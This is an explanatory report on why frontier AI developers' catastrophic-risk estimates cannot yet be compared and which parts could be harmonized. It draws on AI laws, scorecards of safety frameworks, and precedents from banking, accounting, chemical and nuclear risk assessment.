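# Harmonized methods for estimating frontier AI risk across developers

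## Why developers' risk estimates cannot yet be compared

Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Before releasing a new system, each developer tries to judge whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the shutdown of a power grid. Each uses its own definition of catastrophe, imagined attackers and tests, so nobody can compare their results to learn which system is more dangerous. Harmonization would mean that developers agree on some or all parts of an estimate: the definitions, scenarios, structure of the calculation, input numbers, method of questioning experts, review and reporting. Nuclear engineers, chemical safety analysts, climate scientists and bank supervisors have all tried versions of this.

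### The parts of an estimate

Even the word "risk" has two standard meanings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a general management standard with safety standards. The former defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, while the latter define it as the probability of a harm together with its severity. The safety meaning is the relevant one here.

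Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of an accident by breaking it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining those probabilities. Its first large application was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two diagrams that study used. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward, through AND and OR gates, to the component failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts with an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and moves forward, branching on whether each safety system works or fails.

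In AI risk assessment, a risk model is an explicit chain from a source of risk to a harm, with a probability or a size attached to each link. It is not itself an AI model. Its output is usually expected harm, generally per year, which is the number of attempts times the probability that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success.

In an invented example, criminal groups use an AI system to attack hospital networks 40 times a year. Each attempt has a 0.5 probability of breaking in. Attackers who break in have a 0.2 probability of reaching the backups undetected, and those who do have a 0.1 probability of keeping the hospital shut long enough to do serious damage. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. If each success causes $50 million of damage, expected harm is 40 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $20 million a year.

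The AI system causes only part of that expected harm. Uplift is the increase in an actor's success, speed or scale from using the system, compared with a stated baseline. If the same groups would succeed in 0.4% of attempts without any generative AI, expected harm would still be $8 million a year, and the uplift would be the remaining $12 million.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, assess the same system. They agree on every fact above and differ only in what they choose to calculate.

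| Choice | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Attackers without generative AI: $20m − $8m = $12m a year | Attackers who already have a rival's AI, and succeed 0.8% of the time: $20m − $16m = $4m a year |
| Scenario | Criminals against hospitals: $20m a year | A state-backed team against a power grid, with 2 attempts, a 5% chance each and $1bn per success: $100m a year |
| Time span | One year: $20m | Three years of service: $60m |

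These choices compound, so two developers can publish very different figures for the same system. If A reports the yearly uplift for hospitals and B reports total expected harm for the power grid over three years, A publishes $12 million and B publishes $300 million. A reader who saw only these figures would think B's system was 25 times as dangerous. Reporting probabilities instead of dollar amounts does not help much, because they also depend on the time period. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful hospital attack is about 33% over one year and 70% over three.

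Expected harm also does not show how bad a single event would be. A 0.2% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected harm of $20 million a year, the same as the hospital attacks, but most people would want to know which risk they faced.

The disagreement over baselines is real. As METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records, OpenAI measures the help its AI gives a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.)

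Both baselines appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. Most rest on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are required; METR found them in nine of twelve frameworks. The developer tests what the model can do and infers that the risk is tolerable below the threshold, without working through the full calculation above. That inference depends on assumptions about the number of attempts and the harm per success, but readers usually cannot see them. The frameworks are outwardly similar, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's first framework with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months.

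### What the law requires

Legislators have since made such frameworks compulsory, or nearly so, for the largest developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the same measures recur across US state bills and international approaches, including a safety framework, public disclosure and a risk assessment. The recurring measures do not include a method for the assessment.

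The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by signing a voluntary code. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory identifies each systemic risk, develops scenarios for it, gathers background information, tests the AI model, models the risk, estimates it, and decides whether it is acceptable. These steps roughly match those of a PRA, but the Code leaves most of the details to the signatory, who chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided the choice is "appropriate". The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts have reached no consensus on a definition.

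The Code requires companies to estimate risk, but they can set their risk tiers without using the estimates. According to the passage that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities and "may additionally" use risk estimates. Signatories have one small opening for joint work, which is that they may draw on surveys and estimates produced with other providers when they forecast when they will reach their next tier.

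The EU duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling models. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, so the AI Office is one of the few bodies that can read several developers' estimates side by side.

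California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds and uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, from which it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It must also send summaries of the risks from using its models internally to the state, normally every three months. The section does not prescribe a method for estimating risk, but it requires each developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". That requirement would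 cover a common estimation method if the industry ever agreed on one.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened registration for developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

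New York's statute gives developers a shared threshold for severity. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes its definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. California uses the same two figures. But the quoted definition gives no figure for probability, only the words "foreseeable and material," so one developer could read "material" as one chance in ten and another as one in ten thousand without either breaking the law.

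In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before New York's city council, and none could say clearly how great the risk of catastrophic harm from their systems was, according to a Chinese-language news report (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).

The American approach deliberately lets developers design their own risk management. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 does this because companies hold most of the expertise. The companies disclose their evidence, and government checks their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney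 general's suspicions. Even perfect checking would establish only that each developer had kept to its own framework, so their risk estimates still could not be compared.

### Twelve frameworks against one yardstick

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen developers promised to write one. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, rated each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria were grouped under four equally weighted headings. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

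| Developer | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
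| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |

None of the twelve frameworks attached a probability or a severity to a risk model, which matters more here than their low total scores. Cohere graded some harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplied likelihood by severity by observability, but neither connected the result to a scenario. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, for publishing threat scenarios and committing to map the causal pathways behind them. xAI came next with 31%, for setting out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI help. The rest scored between 4% and 29%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and those that put figures on severe harm used different ones. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths, while OpenAI set its threshold at death or grave injury for thousands.

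Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking conditions outside the model, such as how skilled attackers are becoming. In the hospital example, those conditions drive the number of attempts and the baseline, so a developer that ignores them is estimating only one of the factors that are multiplied together to get the risk.

Stelling and colleagues also found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let the company judge its safeguards by the risk it adds, given what competitors are already doing. Developer B uses this baseline in the first table. If every developer measures against the others, each can truthfully report a small uplift of $4 million while total expected harm climbs from $8 million to $20 million.

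Developers could close only part of the gap by copying one another. The team calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Overall it was 54%, three times the median of 18%. It reached 75% for governance (committees, audits, reporting lines) but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. Companies can copy good governance practice, which most have not adopted, but no framework yet contains a good quantitative estimate for them to copy.

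The study scored documents and excluded internal practice and the reports that accompany individual models, where a developer may say more. It scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% overall but Meta only 5%, against 21% here, because it counted different things. Outside assessments of developers are therefore also hard to compare. The findings about missing numbers are more reliable than the ranking, since anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

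Some of the frameworks have changed since then. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that the team assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a newer scorecard, but it does not repeat the team's assessment. It grades nine companies on governance, transparency and documented harms as well as on their frameworks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that none earned better than a C+. Anthropic ranked first, but the institute still urged it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

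Jackson and colleagues want standard methods because regulators otherwise receive qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. They concede that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system may fail, which suits a reactor far better than a general-purpose AI system. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, favours starting with mandated transparency, on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

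## What comparability means, and which parts of an estimate can be made common

Two risk estimates are comparable when any difference between them comes from the systems, not from the estimators. Bank supervisors have defined this most fully, because they need to know whether a bank that reports low risk is really safer than its rivals. The Basel Committee, which writes international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses, sets three conditions for perfect comparability in *The regulatory framework* (2013). First, banks with identical risks must arrive at the same figure, and banks with different risks must arrive at figures that differ in proportion. Second, a bank's figure must change over time only if its risks do. Third, outsiders must be able to understand and explain any differences that remain.

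Comparability differs from reproducibility, which is how closely different teams agree when they estimate the same thing, and from validity, which is how close an estimate is to the true risk. Suppose ten teams all estimate $20 million a year for a system whose true expected harm is $200 million a year. Their estimates are highly reproducible but not valid. If their method also understates the risk of every other system tenfold, people can still use it to compare systems, because a system with three times the risk gets three times the figure. A rule that assigned $20 million to every system would be perfectly reproducible, but people couldn't use it to tell which systems were riskier.

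Accountants call this last problem uniformity. *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes accounting rules for companies in many countries, quotes the principle that comparability "is not enhanced by making unlike things look alike". An IASB staff paper gives the example of two airlines that both list "aircraft" as an asset. One may fly freight over long distances and the other passengers over short ones, so their planes lose value at different rates, which the shared label hides.

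### The parts that developers could share

Developers could agree on any part of an estimate without agreeing on the rest. The unit of harm and the baseline are the simplest parts to start with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common risk thresholds for several developers. It measures cyber harm in dollars a year and biological harm in casualties, because converting deaths into dollars would introduce another disputed number. Its cyber baseline, the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, is $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. Every dollar figure in the cyber model scales with this baseline, so two developers who agreed to count dollars against a no-AI baseline could still produce estimates that differ thirtyfold.

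Agreeing on scenarios probably matters more. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an EU project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. It rates the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk. Teams analysing a ruptured pipe considered different lengths of pipe, and some assumed that ammonia would escape from one broken end while others assumed both. They also understood words such as "catastrophic" and "likely" differently. A fully specified scenario removes these differences, but it cannot cover accidents that nobody thought to specify. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop with 22 experts suggested that many current AI risk estimates are lower bounds for this reason.

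Developers who agree on a scenario can still connect its steps in different ways. Someone making a biological weapon might synthesise the agent, take it from a culture collection or isolate it from the environment. If each route has a 0.1 chance of success and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. A developer who models acquisition as a single step with a 0.1 chance would understate the chance of success by nearly two thirds. A common model structure removes such discrepancies. Jackson and colleagues suggest that developers could share building blocks, such as a standard list of the steps in an attack. In cybersecurity they could start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

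Teams that use the same structure can still fill it with different numbers. Some of the chemical teams took different failure rates from the same database because they disagreed about which entry applied. Anterola and colleagues had a similar problem within their own model when they used two methods to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over a company's network. In a simulated attack, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives 0.60. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 0.084, about a seventh as much. They took the stage probabilities from an earlier study of ransomware, where AI helps most at different stages, and they don't resolve the discrepancy.

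Test scores are inputs too, and they depend on test settings. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, using OpenAI's own testing software. The best result in the public study of all 1,507 tasks was about 20%. Readers cannot tell how much of that gap comes from a better model and how much from a different test. Common settings would remove that ambiguity, although they would not show how well benchmark scores predict success in attacking a real company.

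When data are missing, developers ask experts. A common protocol specifies how to word the questions and combine the answers, but each developer may still choose different experts. Participants at the workshop pointed out that few people understand both AI and a subject such as virology well enough to give meaningful estimates. Developers that follow the same protocol may therefore end up asking the same people.

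Outside review can catch arithmetic mistakes and departures from an agreed method, but it cannot catch a mistaken assumption the reviewers share with the developer. Reviewers of a flood model can also check it against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues note that reviewers of AI risk models have no such record because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

An agreement that covered only reporting would not change any estimate, but it could help readers see how the estimates differ. If every developer stated its baseline, scenario and time span, readers could often convert one developer's figure into another's terms. According to the IASB staff paper, some people think companies can present their accounts differently without harming comparability, provided they disclose enough for readers to see what differs. Lauridsen and colleagues also want analysts to report their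 assumptions clearly, but they concede that reporting all of them is difficult.

### Where the error comes from

Errors in risk estimates usually multiply. It is easier to separate them on a logarithmic scale, where they add and where each step of 1 is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude:

log₁₀(estimate) = log₁₀(true risk) + common bias + method effect + system bias + analyst scatter

Common bias is the error that all developers' estimates share, for example because they all rely on the same undercount of attackers. The method effect comes from the scenarios, structure and inputs a developer chooses. System bias arises when a method suits one AI system better than another. Analyst scatter is the difference between the results of teams that follow the same instructions. It can be large, and Lauridsen and colleagues note that analysts have reached significantly different results with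 the same computer code.

If two developers adopt the same method, the method effect is the same for both and cancels when someone compares their estimates, but it remains in each estimate as part of the common bias. A shared method does not remove system bias, and it reduces analyst scatter only if its instructions are more precise than the old ones.

Suppose developers A and B each assess their own system using separate methods, and B's true risk is three times A's, a gap of 0.48 on a base-10 log scale. Suppose also that analyst scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5, that the separate methods add an error with a standard deviation of 1.0, and that all these errors are independent and normally distributed. The difference between the two estimates then has a variance of 2 × (0.5² + 1.0²) = 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The true gap is 0.30 of that standard deviation, so B's estimate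 would be higher than A's about 62% of the time.

With one shared method, the variance falls to 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.71. The estimates now put B above A about 75% of the time, which is an improvement but still leaves one comparison in four wrong. To get 95% of rankings right, the true risks would have to differ about 15-fold with a shared method and about 400-fold with separate ones. These spreads are illustrative, but a standard deviation of 1.0 is not unreasonably large, given that the chemical teams' frequency estimates for some accidents differed by up to four orders of magnitude.

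### Ranking systems and testing them against a limit

Suppose a government bans any system whose expected harm exceeds $100 million a year. System A's true figure is $60 million and system B's is $180 million, so only B should fail. If the shared method understates harm tenfold, the estimates centre on $6 million and $18 million. The ranking is right, but both systems pass. If the method overstates harm tenfold, both fail.

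| Method | Puts B above A | Finds B over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate methods, correct on average | 62% | 59% |
| One shared method, no bias | 75% | 70% |
| One shared method, ten times too low | 75% | 7% |

So a shared method can improve the ranking while making the test against the limit much worse. The tenfold error is plausible. If the available methods scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1.0, as in the example, and developers happen to settle on one of them, there is about a 16% chance that it understates risk at least tenfold.

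Lauridsen and colleagues found some evidence that teams agree more on rankings than on absolute figures. The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents at the plant were most serious, despite large differences in the frequencies they assigned. However, the teams were ranking accidents within one plant rather than comparing plants, and methods that ignored probability could give completely different rankings. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly that two AI risk models may give different figures for yearly damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know. They argue that analysts may need conservative assumptions and upper bounds to set thresholds.

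Developers sometimes use relative tests, such as the competitor clauses that Stelling and colleagues found in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks. If an estimate understates every company's risk tenfold, each company's share of the total stays the same, so the test gives the same result however large the total is.

An absolute test can give the right result despite a large bias if the estimate is far from the limit. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative calculation, giving the public access to a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year of expected cyber harm. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's law. Even the lowest baseline in their range gives $13.6 billion, so a tenfold overestimate would not change the result. If only vetted customers had access, the estimate would be $0.32 billion, which is below the limit, but a tenfold underestimate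 would reverse that result. The comparison is also loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because California's figure applies to a single incident while theirs adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

### When a common method hides real differences

The same calculation could make a careful and a careless developer look alike. Anterola and colleagues multiply the estimated harm from unrestricted public access by a number that depends on how the developer releases the system. Publishing the model's weights, so that anyone can copy and modify it, doubles the estimate. Filtering dangerous requests multiplies it by 0.60 for the least skilled attackers and by 0.45 for the most skilled, which brings the total down to $39.3 billion. Any two developers that filter requests get the same multipliers, however good their filters are.

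Safeguards vary widely in practice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection "still varies across companies". A 40-fold difference in effort is hard to reconcile with one default value for every developer, although it does not mean that one-fortieth as many attackers get through.

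Suppose that A and B have equally capable systems, but A's filters let through 30% of the harm and B's let through 90%. B's true risk is again three times A's. Using a default of 0.6 for both doubles A's figure and cuts B's by a third, so their estimates are the same on average. The estimates then rank the two correctly 50% of the time, down from 62% with separate methods. The shared input removes the difference that a regulator would want to see, and A gets no credit for having built better filters.

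Anterola and colleagues call their multipliers "uncited author priors" and want auditors to replace them. They also break the multiplier into parts an auditor could investigate: the share of attackers who can get access, how much capability they retain, how fast they can work, how often they escape detection, and how much leaks out by other routes. Developers could use the same formula and the same rules for measuring each part, but with their own values. If a developer had no audited figures, the default could be 1.0, which gives no credit for safeguards. A would then have a reason to get its filters audited, and B could not get credit based on A's reputation.

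A shared method can also fit one developer's systems better than another's. The chemical teams found that their usual models did not apply to the plant's very long feed pipeline. Tests of AI systems have a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues want to fix the computing budget for their simulated network attack at 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Scores are hard to compare without a fixed budget, because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. But a system that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. The system that gains most from long runs would therefore look safer than it is, since a well-funded attacker could pay for a longer run.

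Biological tests are also uneven in what they cover. Most measure help with planning and with some parts of enhancing an agent, where chatbots are most useful. AI that automates laboratory work could help more with acquiring and formulating the agent, so a common method built on the existing tests would understate the risk from a developer that specialises in such systems.

In the ranking example, suppose the shared method fits A's system but understates the risk from B's tenfold. The estimates would then rank B above A only 23% of the time. Even a 1.8-fold understatement of B's risk would cancel the gain from sharing a method. Overstating B's risk would make the ranking more accurate, but only by luck.

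### The case for and against, premise by premise

The case for harmonization rests on four premises.

1. *Much of the difference between developers' estimates comes from their methods.* If true risks usually differed a hundredfold, separate methods with the spreads above would already rank 90% of pairs correctly, and harmonization would add little.
2. *Teams that use the same method get similar answers.* If analyst scatter were 1.0 instead of 0.5, a shared method would raise correct rankings only from 59% to 63% in the example of A and B.
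3. *The method suits every developer's systems about equally well and lets inputs vary where the systems really differ.* The default for safeguards and the fixed computing budget both put this in doubt.
4. *Someone will act on the comparison.* Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable thresholds, its rivals face pressure to match it, and that a common floor would reduce this pressure. They admit that nobody can yet enforce one. California, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard.

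The case against harmonization also depends on several premises, and someone could accept all of those above and still find it persuasive.

1. *The shared method will be wrong by an amount that nobody can measure.* Without past catastrophes to check against, developers may never find out that they are all ten times too low.
2. *Separate methods would have exposed some of the error.* Jackson and colleagues argue that when models built on different assumptions disagree, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. This premise is weaker if developers already rely on the same tests, experts and data, because their separate estimates would then share many of the same errors anyway.
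3. *People will compare the estimates with absolute limits.* A common bias does little harm if regulators only want to know which system to inspect first. It could do a lot of harm if they treat a low number as permission to release.
4. *Developers will learn to produce low numbers.* The Basel Committee warns that indicators may lose their predictive power once regulators rely on them, and that banks may have incentives to distort their own models when the results determine how much capital they must hold.

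The Basel Committee's history shows why neither extreme is attractive. Its 1988 rules applied a few crude risk weights to broad classes of assets. Anyone could compare two banks' ratios, but the meaning of the comparison was open to question. Later rules let banks use their own models to track risk more closely, and the committee then found material differences between banks that came partly from their modelling choices.

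Developers could agree on the unit of harm, the scenarios and the reporting format, and still run several different risk models on each scenario. That would remove some of the least useful disagreements while keeping those that might reveal a mistake. Lauridsen and colleagues say that any attempt to harmonize procedures should start from an exercise like theirs, in which several teams analyse the same case.

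## Consensus standards and peer review in nuclear power

US nuclear engineers harmonized their methods differently. They agreed on a standard for what a plant's risk assessment must contain, and engineers who did not work on an assessment check it against that standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on these checks when, for example, a plant's owner asks to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer than its licence allows.

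### From one study to a common standard

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to the rest of the US fleet. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and in 1991 it extended the request to earthquakes, fires and other hazards. Most owners responded with a probabilistic risk assessment, but they chose their own methods and levels of detail. Someone comparing two of these assessments often could not tell whether a difference in results came from the plants or from the analysts' methods, and readers of AI developers' risk estimates now have the same problem.

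In 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to encourage probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all its regulatory work, as a complement to its older "deterministic" approach, under which a plant must withstand a fixed set of accidents. Its staff then needed a way to judge whether a particular PRA was good enough to support a decision. *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, describes their current approach.

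The guide relies on a standard from two professional societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). According to the foreword to ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the first version, in 2002, covered only accidents that begin inside a plant running at power. ANS published separate standards for external hazards in 2003 and for fires in 2007, and the societies merged all three in 2008. By the time the first version appeared, 27 years after the Reactor Safety Study, analysts had assessed every US plant at least once.

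### What the standard requires

Everyone who follows the standard calculates the same two quantities. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that overheat the reactor core badly enough to threaten public health if its contents escaped. Large early release frequency counts only those accidents in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The NRC uses the first as a stand-in for later deaths and the second for early deaths, so analysts do not have to predict deaths directly.

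Companies applying to build new reactors use a third quantity, large release frequency, which NRC staff have never defined. The staff encourage applicants to develop a definition from previously approved applications, so two applicants could report the same quantity but define it differently.

The standard divides the work into technical elements. For core damage there are seven:

- identifying the events that could start an accident
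- deciding what equipment must work to stop it
- tracing how the accident could unfold
- modelling how each safety system could fail
- estimating failure rates
- estimating the chance of operator error
- combining everything into a frequency

Analysts repeat this work for each group of hazards, including internal floods, fires, earthquakes and high winds. Each element has high-level requirements, which state its objective in general terms, and supporting requirements, which are the minimum an analyst must do to meet that objective.

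One supporting requirement, SPR-D4, concerns what operators do after an earthquake. For every important action that they might fail to take, analysts must determine when the operators would see that something was wrong, how long they would have to act and how long the action would take. Analysts can get these times in one or more of these ways: going through the procedures with plant staff, watching crews in a simulator, calculating how the plant would heat up, or using realistic calculations from a similar plant. For less important actions, they need only confirm the timing by reviewing the procedures with staff.

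Suppose operators have 30 minutes to start a backup pump. One team talks through the procedure with them and concludes that the job takes 12 minutes, while another watches a crew in a simulator and concludes that it takes 24. Their margins are 18 and 6 minutes, and both teams have met the requirement. They must then turn the margin into a probability of failure, and they may use different methods for that too. The NRC published good practices for this step in 2005 that do not depend on any particular method, and a later NRC report evaluated several methods in common regulatory use. Teams can disagree even when they use the same method, so the NRC has had several teams apply each one to separate the effect of the analyst from that of the method.

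This openness is deliberate. The NRC notes that the standards establish what an acceptable assessment should include but not how to meet the requirements, and that "different analysts may make different assumptions" and still comply. Because everyone calculates the same quantities and covers the same elements, the standard removes some of the variation caused by differences in method, but much of it remains. The standard does preserve real differences between plants. Analysts are supposed to use data from their own plant where they can, so an owner with unreliable pumps should get a higher risk estimate than one with good pumps. An AI standard that gave every developer the same default value for its safeguards would mistakenly remove such differences.

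Capability categories rate an assessment by how detailed its model is, how much of its data comes from the plant itself and how realistically it represents the plant's response. Category I is the minimum. Category II represents current good practice, and the NRC expects it to be enough for most decisions. An assessment can reach Category II on one requirement and only Category I on another.

The category an analysis must meet depends on the decision it supports, and sometimes even good practice is not enough. For example, analysts do not normally include pipe failures in their basic model, but an owner who wants to change how it inspects pipes has to add them. An AI standard could make a similar distinction. A rough risk model might be enough to decide which AI system to inspect first, while a decision to release a system's weights would require a much better risk model.

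### How peer review works

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote NEI 17-07, the review procedure that the NRC endorses. Its version for newer reactor types, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), largely follows the same process. The owner should finish assessing its own PRA against the standard before requesting a review. The owner also defines the scope of the review, which can range from a single technical element to the whole assessment.

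The reviewers must have done the kind of analysis they are reviewing, and experience only in reviewing it does not count. They must also know the plant's design. They may not review work that they or their current supervisor performed or supervised. As a group, they must have expertise in every element within the review's scope.

The team reads the documents and then usually walks through the plant to check that the model matches it. The reviewers start with a broad sample and look more closely wherever they find problems. They must see enough to agree on whether the assessment meets each applicable supporting requirement, and at which capability category, but they do not have to check every calculation. They also judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and compare the results with those for similar plants.

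Analysts can make an error and still meet a requirement. According to the NRC, analysts who properly defined the boundaries of most components but forgot a few have met the requirement to define them, while analysts who never defined any have not. Either way, the owner must correct the errors or show that they do not matter for the decision at hand.

Reviewers record problems as "facts and observations" and call the more serious ones findings. The owner can close a problem by fixing it and having an independent team confirm the fix. The standard does not require owners to close every finding before using the assessment, but they must explain how any open finding affects each decision. For example, an owner can change the disputed assumption and show that the important accident sequences stay the same.

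An owner normally needs a full review only once. Later changes count either as maintenance, which needs no review, or as an upgrade, which needs a review of the changed parts. A change is an upgrade if the owner

- uses a method that was not in the reviewed assessment,
- applies an existing method in a new context, or
- makes a change that brings additional supporting requirements into play, such as adding a model of a new hazard.

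Adding another year of pump failures to the same calculation would normally be maintenance.

A method that is new to the field goes through two reviews. In the first, reviewers with relevant expertise examine the method in detail, including its data, assumptions and equations, and send a summary report to the NRC. In the second, reviewers check whether a particular plant has applied it correctly. If the first review leaves any finding open, owners cannot use the method to support a licensing request unless they submit it to the NRC for a decision. Greg Bowman, then a deputy director in the NRC's reactor office, called this route a key element of the 2020 revision.

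### What the regulator does and what the law requires

The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* describes a framework with three parts: the staff's position on what makes an assessment acceptable, a consensus standard that the staff have endorsed, and an endorsed peer review process. The first part matters because the staff review the industry's standard requirement by requirement. For each one, they record no objection, add a clarification or attach a qualification that resolves a technical concern.

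Some of these edits change a single word. SPR-D4 originally required analysts to "estimate" the timing of operators' actions. NRC staff changed this to "determine", because "estimate" implied that judgement alone was enough. Another seismic requirement let analysts "specify" the criteria for leaving equipment out of the detailed analysis, and the staff changed "specify" to "justify". They also added to the peer review principles that reviewers should have no conflicts of interest that might influence the outcome.

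If an assessment meets the standard as edited and has passed peer review, the NRC assumes it is technically correct. NRC staff can still audit it, but they normally save both sides work by skipping a detailed review and concentrating on the key assumptions and the problems peer reviewers raised.

The guide is voluntary. It describes one acceptable approach, and owners may use another if they can justify it. For about two decades, owners have used the guide mainly to support requests they chose to make, although some of the programmes they can opt into have binding PRA requirements.

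10 CFR 50.71(h) applies to companies that hold a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor. They must have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) by the time they first load fuel, maintain it, and upgrade it every four years until the reactor closes permanently. Nearly all operating US reactors have older types of licence, so this rule does not apply to them.

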